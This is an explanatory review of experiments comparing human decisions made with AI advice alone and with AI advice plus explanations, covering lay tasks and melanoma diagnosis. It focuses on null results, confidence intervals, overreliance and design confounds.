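# When explanations make no significant difference: null results in studies of explained and unexplained AI decisions

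## What the experiments compare, and what "no significant difference" means

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to give people reasons along with an AI system's outputs. In this literature, an explanation is information that accompanies an output and is meant to convey why the system produced it. Haag (2026) observes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* that designers frequently assume such information helps people decide, and that transparency rules often demand it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) describe two such rules in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions about them, and US credit law requires lenders to state their reasons for refusing a loan. Yet when experimenters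 compare people who get an explanation with people who get the same output without one, they often find no statistically significant difference between the groups.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used the usual design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each of them to judge 50 descriptions of individuals. Half the participants used census records to decide whether each person had a high or a low income, and the other half used criminal defendants' records to decide whether each one had reoffended within two years. Within each half, 50 people saw only the description (the unaided condition), 50 also saw an AI system's prediction (the advice-only condition), and 50 saw the description, the prediction and an explanation (the explained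 condition). The explanation was a rule naming a few features that settled the prediction regardless of the person's other features. An invented example is "if the person is married and has a degree, predict high income".

On the census records, both groups with AI help were more accurate than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from each other. On the defendants' records, no two of the three groups differed significantly.

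The advice-only group is what makes the census result readable. People in the explained condition have two things that unaided people lack, the advice and the explanation, and a comparison between those two groups lumps the benefits together. Suppose unaided people get 60% of cases right, people with advice 70%, and people with advice and an explanation 71%. Then:

explained − unaided = (advice-only − unaided) + (explained − advice-only)

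11 points = 10 points + 1 point

A researcher who ran only the explained and unaided groups would see the 11 points but could not split them between the advice and the explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues write that, without the advice-only group in their own data, "a reasonable but flawed inference" would have been that explanations improve decisions. The last term is the explanation's own contribution, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) likewise defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy with and without it.

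The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. When Haag pooled the published experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations outperformed unaided people by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), but outperformed people who received only the advice by less than a tenth of one. Haag also discarded 82 candidate reports because they had neither kind of comparison group.

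Advice-only conditions also differ in how much information they give people. In the loan-approval experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people in the AI condition saw the prediction along with the system's confidence and accuracy. The experiment therefore tested what an explanation adds to all three, rather than to a bare "approve" or "reject".

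### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it counted towards the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. For a loan application, they may be a plain list. Binns and colleagues showed participants a list that scored existing debts at minus 7. One participant thought the information was relevant but "kinda out of proportion".

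A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In the experiment of *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), participants read that the AI system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had had an advanced degree, and also if he had owned an office plant. The second statement is true of the model, but owning a plant is unlikely to raise his salary. The experiment was about this difference between what would change the prediction and what would change the salary. The rules that Alufaisan and colleagues used instead identify what would have to stay the same for the prediction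 to stay the same, but Haag groups them with counterfactual explanations.

Example-based explanations describe similar past cases and how they turned out. Binns and colleagues invented a driver named Sarah, aged 35 with 17 years' experience. An insurer's computer had refused her its cheapest premium. The insurer explained the decision by citing another customer, Claire, aged 38 with 18 years' experience and similar habits, who had an accident the following year.

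Language models can also explain predictions in prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a class and then explain each prediction. For one 17-year-old, it predicted a pass and wrote several paragraphs citing, among other things, no previously failed classes, a wish to go to university and very little drinking at weekends. The effect of such an explanation is harder to isolate because the same process produces both the prediction and the explanation. When the researchers asked for explanations in three styles, from neutral to propagandistic, changing the style changed the prediction in 3 of 58 student cases and 2 of 58 census cases. They tested people only on cases where the prediction stayed the same, so that every group saw the same advice.

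A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but carries no useful information. The idea comes from a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, recount that for small requests, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies". Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to a mock diet app. One group of users read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Another group read that the app would use the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs and build a plan from them. Researchers need a placebic group as well as an advice-only group to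 tell whether an explanation's content matters. If real explanations beat bare advice but do no better than placebic ones, people are responding mainly to the presence of a reason rather than to its content.

### What the studies measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that people get right, and measuring it requires cases with known answers. Reliance is how far people's decisions follow the AI's advice. Reliance can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the AI advises on 100 two-way choices and is right on 80 of them. Someone in the advice-only condition follows 64 of the 80 good predictions and 8 of the 20 bad ones. Rejecting the other 12 bad predictions gives the right answer, so this person gets 64 + 12 = 76 cases right. Someone in the explained condition follows 70 of the good predictions and 14 of the bad ones, and gets 70 + 6 = 76 right. Accuracy is the same, but reliance is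 84 cases in the explained condition and 72 in the advice-only condition, and overreliance, the following of wrong advice, is 14 cases compared with 8.

Marusich and colleagues found something close to this. Among their 320 participants, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw only predictions and people who also read GPT-4o's reasoning, but those who read neutrally worded explanations followed the AI significantly more often. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from following wrong predictions. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that gains in accuracy are just as ambiguous. People may have become better at telling good advice from bad, or they may have accepted more advice from a system that was usually right.

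Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) combined eight items into its trust score, including "I am confident in the decision aid" and "I am wary of the decision aid". It measured overreliance and underreliance separately, using participants' behaviour. Many early studies used only a questionnaire. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 15 measured how trustworthy participants thought the model was. Such ratings don't show whether participants made better decisions.

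Perceived fairness matters most for people subject to a decision. Binns and colleagues told participants about invented people whom a computer had turned down, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" and "I understand the process by which the decision was made". Participants in such studies don't decide cases themselves, so there is no unaided condition. The studies compare people who learn only the decision with people who also get an explanation.

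An explanation may well have no detectable effect on one of these outcomes and a clear effect on another, so the claim that "explanations made no difference" is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome.

### What a null result rules out

In a hypothetical experiment with 50 people in each group, the group given only the AI's advice gets 70% of cases right and the group also given explanations gets 71%, with a p-value of 0.6.

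The p-value is the probability that chance alone (who landed in which group, which cases they saw) would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the explanation made no difference. Here chance would do so about six times in ten, so a gap of one point is unremarkable. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and a comparison that doesn't meet this threshold is a null result. People often misread the 0.6 as the probability that the explanation has no effect.

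A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. In the invented experiment, the interval runs from −3 to +5 percentage points. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a gain of 4 points and a loss of 2.

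Suppose a second team runs the same experiment with 200 people in each group and gets the same 70% and 71%. Its interval runs from −1 to +3. This null result is far more useful than the first because it makes a gain of 4 or 5 points implausible, which the smaller experiment could not do. Halving the width of the interval took four times as many people. The p-value has also fallen, from 0.6 to about 0.3, so anyone who took a high p-value as strong evidence of no effect would wrongly think the smaller experiment gave the stronger evidence.

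To compare studies that score people on different scales, researchers convert differences into effect sizes. The common one here is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The invented intervals assume that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, close to the 10.9 that Alufaisan and colleagues observed across all their participants. One point is therefore an effect size of 0.1, so the smaller experiment's interval becomes −0.3 to +0.5 and the larger one's −0.1 to +0.3. By a widely used convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the smaller experiment's interval still includes a medium-sized benefit. Whether a gain of 3 points would be worth having depends on the task rather than on this convention, and researchers must decide that before they run an equivalence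 test.

A significance test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant difference when there is no true effect, and the 0.05 threshold holds the rate of these errors to 5% in such cases. A false negative is a null result when there is a true effect. No threshold automatically caps the rate of false negatives, which depends on the size of the effect and how many people took part. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a study with 80% power, which has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size its planners assumed and so will miss it one time in five. If the true effect is smaller, the study will miss it more often.

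Comparing p-values across pairs of groups can also mislead. In the census data of Alufaisan and colleagues, both the advice-only group (p < 0.01) and the explained group (p < 0.001) outperformed the unaided group. The smaller p-value for the explained group does not show that the explanation improved performance, since the direct comparison between the explained and advice-only groups gave p = 0.28.

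Medical statisticians sum up the general problem with the title of a short *BMJ* note by Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Altman and Bland thought that misreading non-significant findings was a far greater problem than significant results too small to matter. Pawel and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two pairs of studies from a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. In both pairs, the original and the repeat had null results. One pair had very few observations and large estimated effects with very wide intervals, so it was inconclusive. The other had larger samples, estimates nearer zero and narrower intervals, which gave some support to the view that the effect was negligible.

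Alufaisan and colleagues report in their abstract "no conclusive evidence" that explanations have a meaningful impact, which is a statement about absence of evidence. In their discussion, they go further and deny that low power was to blame, because they designed the study to detect a medium effect. With 50 people in each group and scores spread as widely as theirs were overall, the confidence interval would extend a little over 4 points either side of the observed difference. The explanation could therefore have had a modest benefit or done modest harm.

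## Experiments on accuracy with lay participants

Alufaisan and colleagues expected people who saw explanations to be more accurate than people who saw only the AI's predictions, to follow the AI more often and to beat its accuracy more often. Their data supported none of these expectations. Of the 200 people who saw AI advice, 14 scored higher than the AI did on the same cases, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

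The AI's accuracy mattered much more. It averaged 84% on the census cases and 69% on the defendants. The software drew 50 cases at random for each person, so the AI was more accurate for some participants than for others. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy was associated with about 0.7 of a point more human accuracy. Unaided people got 63.7% of the defendants right, only about 5 points below the AI, which probably explains why even the advice made no significant difference there. The participants' accounts suggest that explanations may also have had little effect because many people weren't using the advice being explained. Eighty of the 200 described working from the data without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said that they relied mainly on it.

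### Two more early null results

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, chose a task in which participants who always agreed with the AI would usually have been wrong. Participants read comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing between four bands (under 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, over 75%). The researchers had 54 other people rate each comment to establish the correct answers. They deliberately picked many comments that their model had misjudged, and measured against the new ratings, it put only 37.5% in the correct band. They reasoned that an explanation is useful only if people overturn more of the model's mistakes than its correct predictions, and that showing this requires many mistakes to overturn.

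The main experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six conditions, and each person judged 48 comments. Unaided participants judged 54.4% of comments correctly, compared with 52.5% for those who saw the model's prediction and 52.4% for those who also saw red highlighting on the words behind the prediction (p = 0.96). Accuracy was 52.6% when the highlighting marked only the most toxic passage and 51.8% when it marked only toxic keywords. Carton and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit.

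The highlighting did change people's speed and the direction of their errors. People took 11.9 seconds per comment when shown only a prediction, and just under 10 when shown highlighting as well (p = 0.03). When shown highlighting without a prediction, people guessed too low a band for 35% of the comments, compared with 28% for unaided people, and too high a band for 13%, compared with 18%. The researchers suspect that participants concentrated on the red words and missed toxicity elsewhere in the comment. The model also tended to highlight nothing in comments it rated harmless, so the only explanation for those ratings was the absence of red.

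In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) set the AI's accuracy roughly level with people's, so that neither could do well by always deferring to the other. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. Each condition had about 100 participants. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which is harder for an explanation to improve on than the recommendation alone.

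In the main experiment, people judging beer reviews scored 82% unaided, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights on the most influential words (p = 0.24 for the difference between the last two groups). Scores in those two groups varied so little that a true gain of even 2 points from the highlights would be hard to reconcile with the data. The same comparison gave p = 0.22 on the book reviews and p = 0.64 on the LSAT, where short written arguments replaced the highlights.

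Bansal and colleagues tried several kinds of explanation. They highlighted the evidence for the rival answer as well as for the predicted one, and built an "adaptive" version that showed the rival evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. A researcher also picked out convincing phrases by hand, in case the algorithm's highlights were poor. None of these versions led to significantly higher accuracy than the confidence score did. Explanations generally raised accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT they lowered it when the AI was wrong (overreliance), and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

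### Two early gains

The positive results are about as old as the null ones. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid workers. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each, and the AI's accuracy was 87%. Unaided people scored 51.1%, no better than chance. Showing them the AI's prediction raised this to 61.9%. Accuracy was 69.7% when the prediction came with two similar reviews as examples, one genuine and one fake, and 72.5% when it came with a heatmap over the ten most influential words.

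A gain of nearly 11 points from a heatmap is large, but it doesn't show that participants learned to tell good predictions from bad ones. With an AI this far ahead of people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy. People in the heatmap group followed 78.7% of the predictions. Suppose that they did so indiscriminately, accepting right and wrong predictions at the same rate. On a two-way choice, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so their accuracy would have been:

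(0.787 × 0.87) + (0.213 × 0.13) = 0.71

People who saw the real heatmap scored 72.5%, and more frequent agreement with the AI accounts for nearly all of their gain over people who saw only the prediction. Lai and Tan also tested a placebic explanation, a heatmap that highlighted words at random. People who saw it followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. That increase in agreement alone would raise accuracy to about 67%, half of the real heatmap's gain. The real heatmap persuaded people more often than the random one (p < 0.001), so its content had some influence. But people who were told that the AI was about 87% accurate, and were given no explanation, had the highest score of any condition, 74.6%.

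Later researchers classified this experiment differently. Carton and colleagues listed it among studies that generally showed no significant effect of explanations on performance, while Bansal and colleagues listed it among those in which explanations helped. They may have disagreed partly because the experiment also tested explanations without predictions. Heatmaps and examples on their own helped only slightly, and the improvement over unaided people was not significant for examples.

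In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75% of the plates. Unaided people scored 46%, those shown the AI's answer scored 68%, and those also shown explanations scored 74% (p = 0.02).

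The evidence for this 6-point gain is weaker than the p-value suggests. The groups had 18, 19 and 65 people respectively, so the advice-only average is based on just 19 people. The test also treated all 2,016 answers (84 people × 24 plates) as independent, although someone who knows a lot about food will tend to get many plates right. With one score per person, a 6-point difference between groups of this size is significant only if individual scores have a standard deviation below about 11.5 points. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points over 24 questions, and fairly modest differences in skill would raise the total above 11.5. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and report the same main results, which is stronger evidence than the original p-value.

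For half of the plates, each person in the explained group saw four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. When the AI was wrong, however, people scored 63% with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists (p = 0.01). In one of these cases, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant who saw the churros next to four plates of the wrong food had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

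### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest gain. In its experiment, 80 university students, mostly in their twenties and with backgrounds in science and engineering, each answered ten LSAT questions. All of them saw answers predicted by OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten predictions were right. The students were divided into four groups of 20. Those who saw only the predictions scored 48.5%, and those who also read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5%. Students who also saw probabilities for each answer scored 47.0%, and those who also read explanations written by people, taken from Bansal and colleagues, scored 55.5%.

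The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations significantly outperformed each of the other three (p < 0.001), and the differences were large. If one student were chosen at random from that group and one from any other, the chance that the first scored higher would be at least 70 percentage points greater than the chance that the second did. It was also the only group to score higher than the AI itself, which scored 60%.

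More frequent agreement with the AI cannot explain all of this. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% in the prediction-only group. On the questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Six questions in ten belong to the first kind and four to the second, so the gain splits as follows:

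0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

About a third of the improvement came from correcting the AI's mistakes, as advocates of explanations would hope. But that result rests on four questions and 20 people per group, and students with explanations still got more than half of those questions wrong. Cohen and colleagues did no power analysis beforehand. They also had no unaided group for this task, so it is unclear whether predictions without explanations helped or hurt. Their paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying error.

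The same researchers found no benefit from explanations on visual puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight candidates. Another 100 students solved ten puzzles each, again with 20 students per condition and an AI that was right on six puzzles. Unaided students scored 24.6%. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a set of probabilities. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them (p = 1.000 for every pair after correction for multiple tests).

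This null result is complicated by the fact that the groups did not all get their predictions from the same AI. The group with written explanations got them from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the heatmap and probability groups got them from a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the prediction-only group got a mixture. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in every condition, the researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each, so some groups may have had harder puzzles than others.

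A smaller study in the same paper tested the same 27 students in every condition. They answered each puzzle before any help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, not a significant change (p = 0.96). Their confidence did not rise when they saw the AI's answer, but it did when they saw the explanation (p = 0.01). Cohen and colleagues urge caution about null findings from so few people.

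In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether explanations teach people something they can use later without help. Chess players on Mechanical Turk worked through up to ten practice puzzles on two tactics, the fork and the pin, while a chess assistant recommended moves. They then tried up to five test puzzles without the assistant. During practice, one group saw only the recommended moves. Another also got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

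Each puzzle was scored as 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards speed as well as correct play. On the test, the group given actionable explanations averaged 0.129 and the group given placebic (empty) explanations averaged 0.102, a significant difference (p = 0.024). For a player who finds the two correct moves, these scores correspond to times of 30 and 48 seconds. The group without explanations averaged 0.110. Neither explained group differed significantly from it, although Shymanski and colleagues describe the actionable group's advantage over it as close to the threshold for significance.

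During practice, the only significant difference was between the placebic group (0.130) and the group without explanations (0.119), with p = 0.024. The actionable group (0.126) fell between them. The placebic group, which received empty explanations, therefore did better than the group without explanations while the assistant was available, but had the worst scores on the test, when it was not. After the test, participants rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the assistant, and how well the assistant had explained itself. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups, so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in test scores.

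The test scores should be read with some caution because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles for being incomplete, taking over five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes. That left 20 players in the group without explanations and 25 in each of the others. The filter removed 12 of 37 players from the actionable group but 6 of 31 from the placebic group. If it removed weaker players unevenly, it could have created or enlarged the difference in scores.

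### What could account for the split

The experiments that measured accuracy with AI help differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Unaided accuracy | Cases per person | Pay | Explanation | Change from advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues, incomes | 84% | in a chart only | 50 | flat fee | rules | not significant |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, defendants | 69% | 64% | 50 | flat fee | rules | not significant |
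| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | 38% | 54% | 48 | bonus per right answer | highlights | not significant |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | 84% | 85–87% (pilots) | 50 | bonus per right answer, extra above 90% | highlights | not significant |
| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT | 65% | 67% (pilot) | 20 | bonus per right answer, extra for high scores | written arguments | not significant |
| Lai and Tan, fake reviews | 87% | 51% | 20 | bonus per right answer | examples or heatmap | +8 or +11 points |
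| Buçinca and colleagues, plates of food | 75% | 46% | 24 | flat fee | similar plates or ingredients | +6 points |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 60% | 25% | 10 | payment per right answer | text or heatmap | not significant |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 60% | no unaided group | 10 | payment per right answer | text from ChatGPT-5 | +24 points |

The AI's accuracy relative to people's is the factor that best separates the early experiments that found gains from those that didn't. In the two with gains, the AI was 36 and 29 points more accurate than unaided people. On the defendants, the reviews and the LSAT questions of Bansal and colleagues, it was within about 5 points of them, and on the toxic comments it was 17 points worse. Bansal and colleagues noticed the same pattern in eight earlier results where explanations had improved people's performance, including the fake-review and food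 experiments. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one of them, people estimating house prices were off by $331,000 on average without help and by $232,000 with it, while the AI alone was off by $200,000.

The mechanism behind the pattern is clear, because agreeing with the AI more often improves accuracy only when the AI is more accurate than the participant. Carton and colleagues deliberately chose a poor model to rule out such gains. This mechanism can account for nearly all of one reported gain, as the arithmetic for the fake reviews shows.

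Two results fit this pattern less well. On the visual puzzles, the AI was 35 points better than unaided students, yet explanations added no detectable gain, though with 20 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. On the census incomes, the AI was far enough ahead of people for its advice to raise their accuracy, but explanations added no significant gain. None of these experiments varied the AI's accuracy relative to people while holding everything else constant, so the role of relative accuracy is inferred from comparing different studies.

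Task difficulty is hard to separate from people's accuracy relative to the AI, because a harder task usually leaves people further behind it. In the fake-review and food-plate tasks, people chose between two answers and, without help, did no better than guessing. People with no view of their own may be easier to sway, and a heatmap or a list of ingredients may be enough to sway them. This is conjecture, and the visual puzzles count against any simple version of it, since students found them very hard too.

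A randomised comparison gives direct evidence that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on what the advice-only group saw. When Lai and Tan told people that the AI was 87% accurate, the people's own accuracy rose to slightly above that of the heatmap group. If the comparison group had seen that statement from the start, a heatmap group without it would have shown no advantage. Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence in each answer, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two experiments. It does not explain the 2026 LSAT result, where students who saw probabilities did no better than students who saw only a prediction, and both groups scored far below the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations.

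Neither incentives nor the number of cases per person separates the experiments that found gains from those that did not. Gains appeared with a flat fee (the plates of food) and with a bonus of about two cents per right answer (the fake reviews), and so did null results. The experiments with around 50 cases per person all had null results, but so did experiments with 20 and 10. Cohen and colleagues used the same payment, number of cases, group size and AI accuracy for the puzzles and the LSAT questions, so none of these can explain why only one task showed a gain.

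Feedback may matter more than the number of cases. Alufaisan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right. Over 50 cases, this feedback gives people a good idea of how far to trust the AI, so an explanation might have little to add. Some participants described learning this way. One person judging book reviews stopped listening to the AI after two wrong answers, and one judging beer reviews started following it every time after making several mistakes alone. But this too is a guess, because none of the experiments compared groups with and without feedback.

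**Type of explanation.** Format alone cannot explain the results, because highlighted words did not help with the toxic comments or the beer and book reviews but accompanied a large gain on the fake reviews. The content of an explanation seems to matter. In the 2026 LSAT experiment, students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 17 points higher than students who read human-written ones, on the same task and with the same AI accuracy. In the chess experiment, actionable explanations likewise led to better test scores than empty ones.

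It is less clear why ChatGPT-5's explanations did so much better. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations of correct answers from a preparation book, but had to write their own arguments for the incorrect answers, matching the others in tone and length. So when the AI was wrong, its explanation was a competent argument for a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the question. Comments on the alternatives may have helped students see that the predicted answer was wrong. Nobody has tested this, and the two sets of explanations also differed in who wrote them and probably in quality.

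To explain why results differed between puzzles and LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, whereas a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into shapes. They add that they cannot isolate this from other differences between their studies, which also varied in the models, the quality of the explanations and the kinds of probabilities used.

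Studies of content moderation show a similar contrast. *BiasX* (2023), with over 450 participants, found that explanations spelling out the stereotype a post implies helped people to recognise subtly toxic posts, whereas the highlighting tested by Carton and colleagues had not helped. The comparison is suggestive at best, because an explanation that spells out a post's prejudice also reveals that the AI considers the post prejudiced. The baseline group in *BiasX* saw no explanation, and unless it saw the AI's verdict in some other form, the improvement combines the benefits of the advice and of its explanation.

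## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors are better able to check an AI's explanation than many of the lay participants, who had little relevant knowledge. A dermatologist who reads that the AI has found black dots at the edge of a mole can look for the dots and knows what they would mean. If explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, experts seem the most likely to benefit.

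### Two experiments on melanoma

A group led from the German Cancer Research Center tested similar explanations in two experiments and got one null result and one significant gain. In both, participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus (an ordinary mole) in magnified photographs.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI system that detects features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two melanoma features. The explanation named the features in words and outlined where the system had found them. Two dermatologists who advised on the design had objected to the usual coloured heatmap because it hid the lesion.

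The experiment had three phases, at least two weeks apart, and 116 clinicians completed it, seven of whom joined at the second phase. They diagnosed images first unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Nobody told them that they were seeing the same 15 images in each phase. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician diagnosed correctly, was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The first increase was significant (p < 0.0001) and the second was not (p = 0.34), although the explanations did raise clinicians' confidence and their stated trust in the AI.

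The explanations also made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1% (p = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase was not significant. The AI was right on about 81% of such images, so agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen by a little under 2 points. On a two-way choice, the net change in accuracy would then be roughly:

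(0.81 × 1.8) − (0.19 × 4.8) = 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 points

That is close to the 0.9 points observed. As with the lay participants who judged beer reviews, following more wrong advice offset much of the benefit of following more correct advice.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, improved the AI and recruited 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. This time balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). One image in 16 is worth about 6 percentage points, so the gain is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

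| | Chanda and colleagues (2024) | Chanda and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| Images per person | 15, one of them a repeat | 16 |
| AI's balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Order of phases | unaided, advice, explanation | advice, explanation |
| Tasks besides diagnosis | rating confidence and trust | none |
| Accuracy with advice only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
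| Difference | +0.9 points | +2.8 points |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −1.0 to +2.8 | +0.6 to +5.0 |

The intervals in the last row follow from the figures above them. With 76 people, a p-value of 0.013 corresponds to a difference about 2.54 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The standard error is therefore 2.8 / 2.54 = 1.1 points, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of 2.8.

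The 2024 interval is less certain, because Chanda and colleagues (2024) adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons. If that adjustment doubled the p-value to 0.34, the interval narrows to about −0.4 to +2.2. But the p-values for agreement with the AI match their published intervals without any adjustment, which favours the wider interval.

The two results don't conflict, although only one is significant. A true gain of 1 or 2 points is well inside both intervals. The two gains differ by 1.9 points, with an interval from about −1 to +5, so chance could easily explain the difference. The proportions of clinicians who improved are even closer. Of those whose accuracy changed when they got explanations, 60% improved in 2024 (52 of 86) and 63% in 2025 (34 of 54).

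Chanda and colleagues (2025) suggest several reasons for the different results. Their participants did not have to rate their confidence or trust, and their AI was more accurate. It also showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier system could show several. Any of these might matter, but the difference between the results may not be real.

The 2025 paper contains a similar contrast. The 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam gained 3.2 points (p = 0.018), and the 25 tracked by the dedicated device gained 2.3 points (p = 0.31). The confidence interval for the second group runs from about −2 to +7 points, which easily includes the first group's gain. The researchers themselves say the smaller group may explain the null result.

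The two experiments probably also had many dermatologists in common, which makes the second less of an independent check on the first. Both teams offered to credit participants as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear on both lists.

**The order of the phases.** A more serious problem affects both experiments. Everyone saw the AI's bare diagnosis first and the explained diagnosis later, on the same images in the same order. What the researchers measured was therefore a sum:

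change = effect of the explanation + effect of doing the task again

Neither design separates the two terms. Doing the task again could help, through practice or because people have already thought about a difficult image, but it could also hurt if they get bored. Chanda and colleagues (2025) argue that memory is unlikely to matter much, citing studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. But people can get better at a task, or more used to an AI's advice, without recognising any of the images.

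The 2025 study could have controlled for practice by showing half the dermatologists the explanations first, or by showing a separate group the diagnosis twice without explanations. It did neither, and a practice effect of a point or two would account for much of the gain. The 2024 result makes this somewhat less of a concern, since clinicians on their third pass through the images improved by only 0.9 points in total. Practice can't have added much there unless the explanations did harm.

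The explanations in the 2024 experiment also described the evidence for each feature as strong or weak, which gave clinicians an idea of the AI's confidence. The advice-only phase included nothing equivalent, so even a significant gain from the explanations would not have shown that the reasons themselves were responsible.

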